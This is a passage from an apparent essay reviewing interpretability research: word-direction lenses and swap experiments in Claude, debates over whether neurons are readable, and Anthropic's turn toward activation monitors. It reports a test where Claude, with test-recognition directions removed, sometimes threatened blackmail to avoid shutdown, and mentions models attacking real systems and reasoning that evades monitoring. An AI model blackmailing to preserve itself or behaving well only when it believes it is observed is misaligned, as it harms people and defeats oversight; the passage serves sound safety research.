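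Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 word directions are strongly active at a time. They use the term J-space for the set of activations that can be built from so few word directions. An activation's J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

### Swapping one word for another

The researchers test whether Claude uses these directions by swapping the amounts of two of them in an activation. In a made-up example, the direction for "soccer" is (1, 0, 0) and the one for "rugby" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which overlap because the sports are related. The activation (5.6, 0.8, 7) is 5 times "soccer" plus 1 times "rugby", with 7 left over in the third entry. Swapping the 5 and the 1 gives (4, 4, 7), and the third entry stays the same.

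After Claude Sonnet 4.5 had silently picked soccer, the researchers made this kind of swap, and the model reported that it had been thinking of rugby. They also tested whether other directions could have the same effect. They split the model's full representation of a concept into a J-space part, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then rescaled both parts to equal size and swapped each separately. Swapping the J-space part moved the new word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from changing the J-space further on in the model, its effect fell to zero.

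The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so some of this was bound to happen, as the researchers acknowledge. The better evidence comes from questions where the swapped word isn't the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the reply, but the lens shows it partway through the model's computation. Replacing it with "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. In another test, the same swap from "France" to "China" changed the answers to four questions, about the capital, language, continent and currency, to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

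The France test is close to the experiment needed to settle whether a model uses an internal map, because researchers make one edit and check whether several answers change to match. But the edit changes a whole country, and nobody moved a city within its country, so a country label would explain the result just as well as a position on a map.

The lens also picks up arithmetic that the model does silently. When Sonnet 4.5 computed 3² − 2 silently while copying out a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. When the model silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". These near misses would make sense if similar numbers have similar representations, as on Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix. The lens can't show the shape itself, though, because it returns only a list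 of words.

For the same reason, I wouldn't read much into Anthropic's observation that the workspace consists almost entirely of words.

 A method that looks only for single words was never going to find images, maps or circles.

Gurnee and colleagues also predicted that, if a model reasons with directions for words it might say, changing what it would say would change how it behaves. They trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but they didn't train its behavior in the task itself. The model then behaved better even in uninterrupted tasks, and removing the newly active directions, for words such as "honest" and "integrity", undid most of the improvement. Ordinary generalization might explain the improvement, but it less easily explains why removing those directions undid most of it.

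### What the rest of the model does

When the researchers removed the most active word directions throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, and it answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, and its summaries and rhyming verse became worse than a much smaller model's.

The division is clearer with a passage in Spanish. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", Claude said that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also encode the language elsewhere, in a form that the swap doesn't affect.

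A commercial model contains simple structure and depends on it for some difficult tasks. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on an open model. But the structure accounts for a small part of the activations and does not explain most of what the model does, including how it handles grammar.

A partial account can still be useful. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, but it never does. Early in the prompt, the lens shows the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed directions for words like these, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Removing them may have affected its judgment in other ways, but the result agrees with the earlier steering experiment on the same model, in which suppressing its recognition of tests also made it behave worse.

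### Are the neurons already readable?

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers gave up on single neurons too early because they misread the evidence for superposition.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, seemingly because the network had too few neurons to represent unrelated things separately. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. He reports that with a better design, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A shortage of neurons should have made the small versions mix unrelated things, but their neurons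 instead covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car.

For language models, he treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, which he calls poles. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's loosest measure.

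Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". That is one job if you go by how the neuron developed, but arguably two if you go by the text it detects. His 90% is best taken as a sign that the mixtures are mostly not arbitrary, which would still be important if true.

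Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, easy to describe concisely, and predictable. In one test, they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons (about 8%) in each layer's selected components, and the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. Thomas McGrath, a co-author, also worked with Michaud on how sparse autoencoders handle curved features.

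That figure came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needs per token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 35 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many per token. If the aim is a short account of how a model arrives at a word, the number matters more than the share, because a higher number makes the account longer. The test doesn't measure whether each neuron is readable, though, and a model could use many thousands of neurons per token that each have a clear function.

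MIT Technology Review collected other criticisms, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. In the distance network, each hidden neuron has one clear function: h₁ gives the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, and h₂ gives the reverse. If the second layer subtracted h₂ instead of adding it, both descriptions would still be correct, but the network would compute x₁ − x₂ instead of the distance. Describing every neuron therefore only partly explains a network, and in a large model the hard part is explaining how the neurons combine. Cammarata accepts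 that it is still unclear how much these combinations matter.

A description based on the passages that activate a neuron most may also fail on prompts unlike any text the researchers examined, which is where a warning would be most valuable. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one original reason for this research was to anticipate harmful behavior before anyone had seen it.

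Even so, neurons seem to be useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested them on open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, as part of an Anthropic fellowship. They chose neurons without labeled examples, using the passages that activated them, automated descriptions and readouts from the Jacobian lens. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled data. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

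### Anthropic's change of plan

Anthropic's interpretability team moved its main effort away from full explanations during 2026. Lindsey, also an author of the workspace paper, writes that the company needs interpretability now to understand misaligned behavior, catch it as it happens, and anticipate how training will affect it.

The team's concern about written reasoning comes partly from recent models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also has incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems. Investigators need to know what the model represented when it acted, which is a much narrower question than how the whole network works.

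This decision could still be right even if Cammarata is right about neurons. If most neurons are readable, they could be useful for monitors long before anyone can explain how millions of them work together. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that directly read a model's activations.
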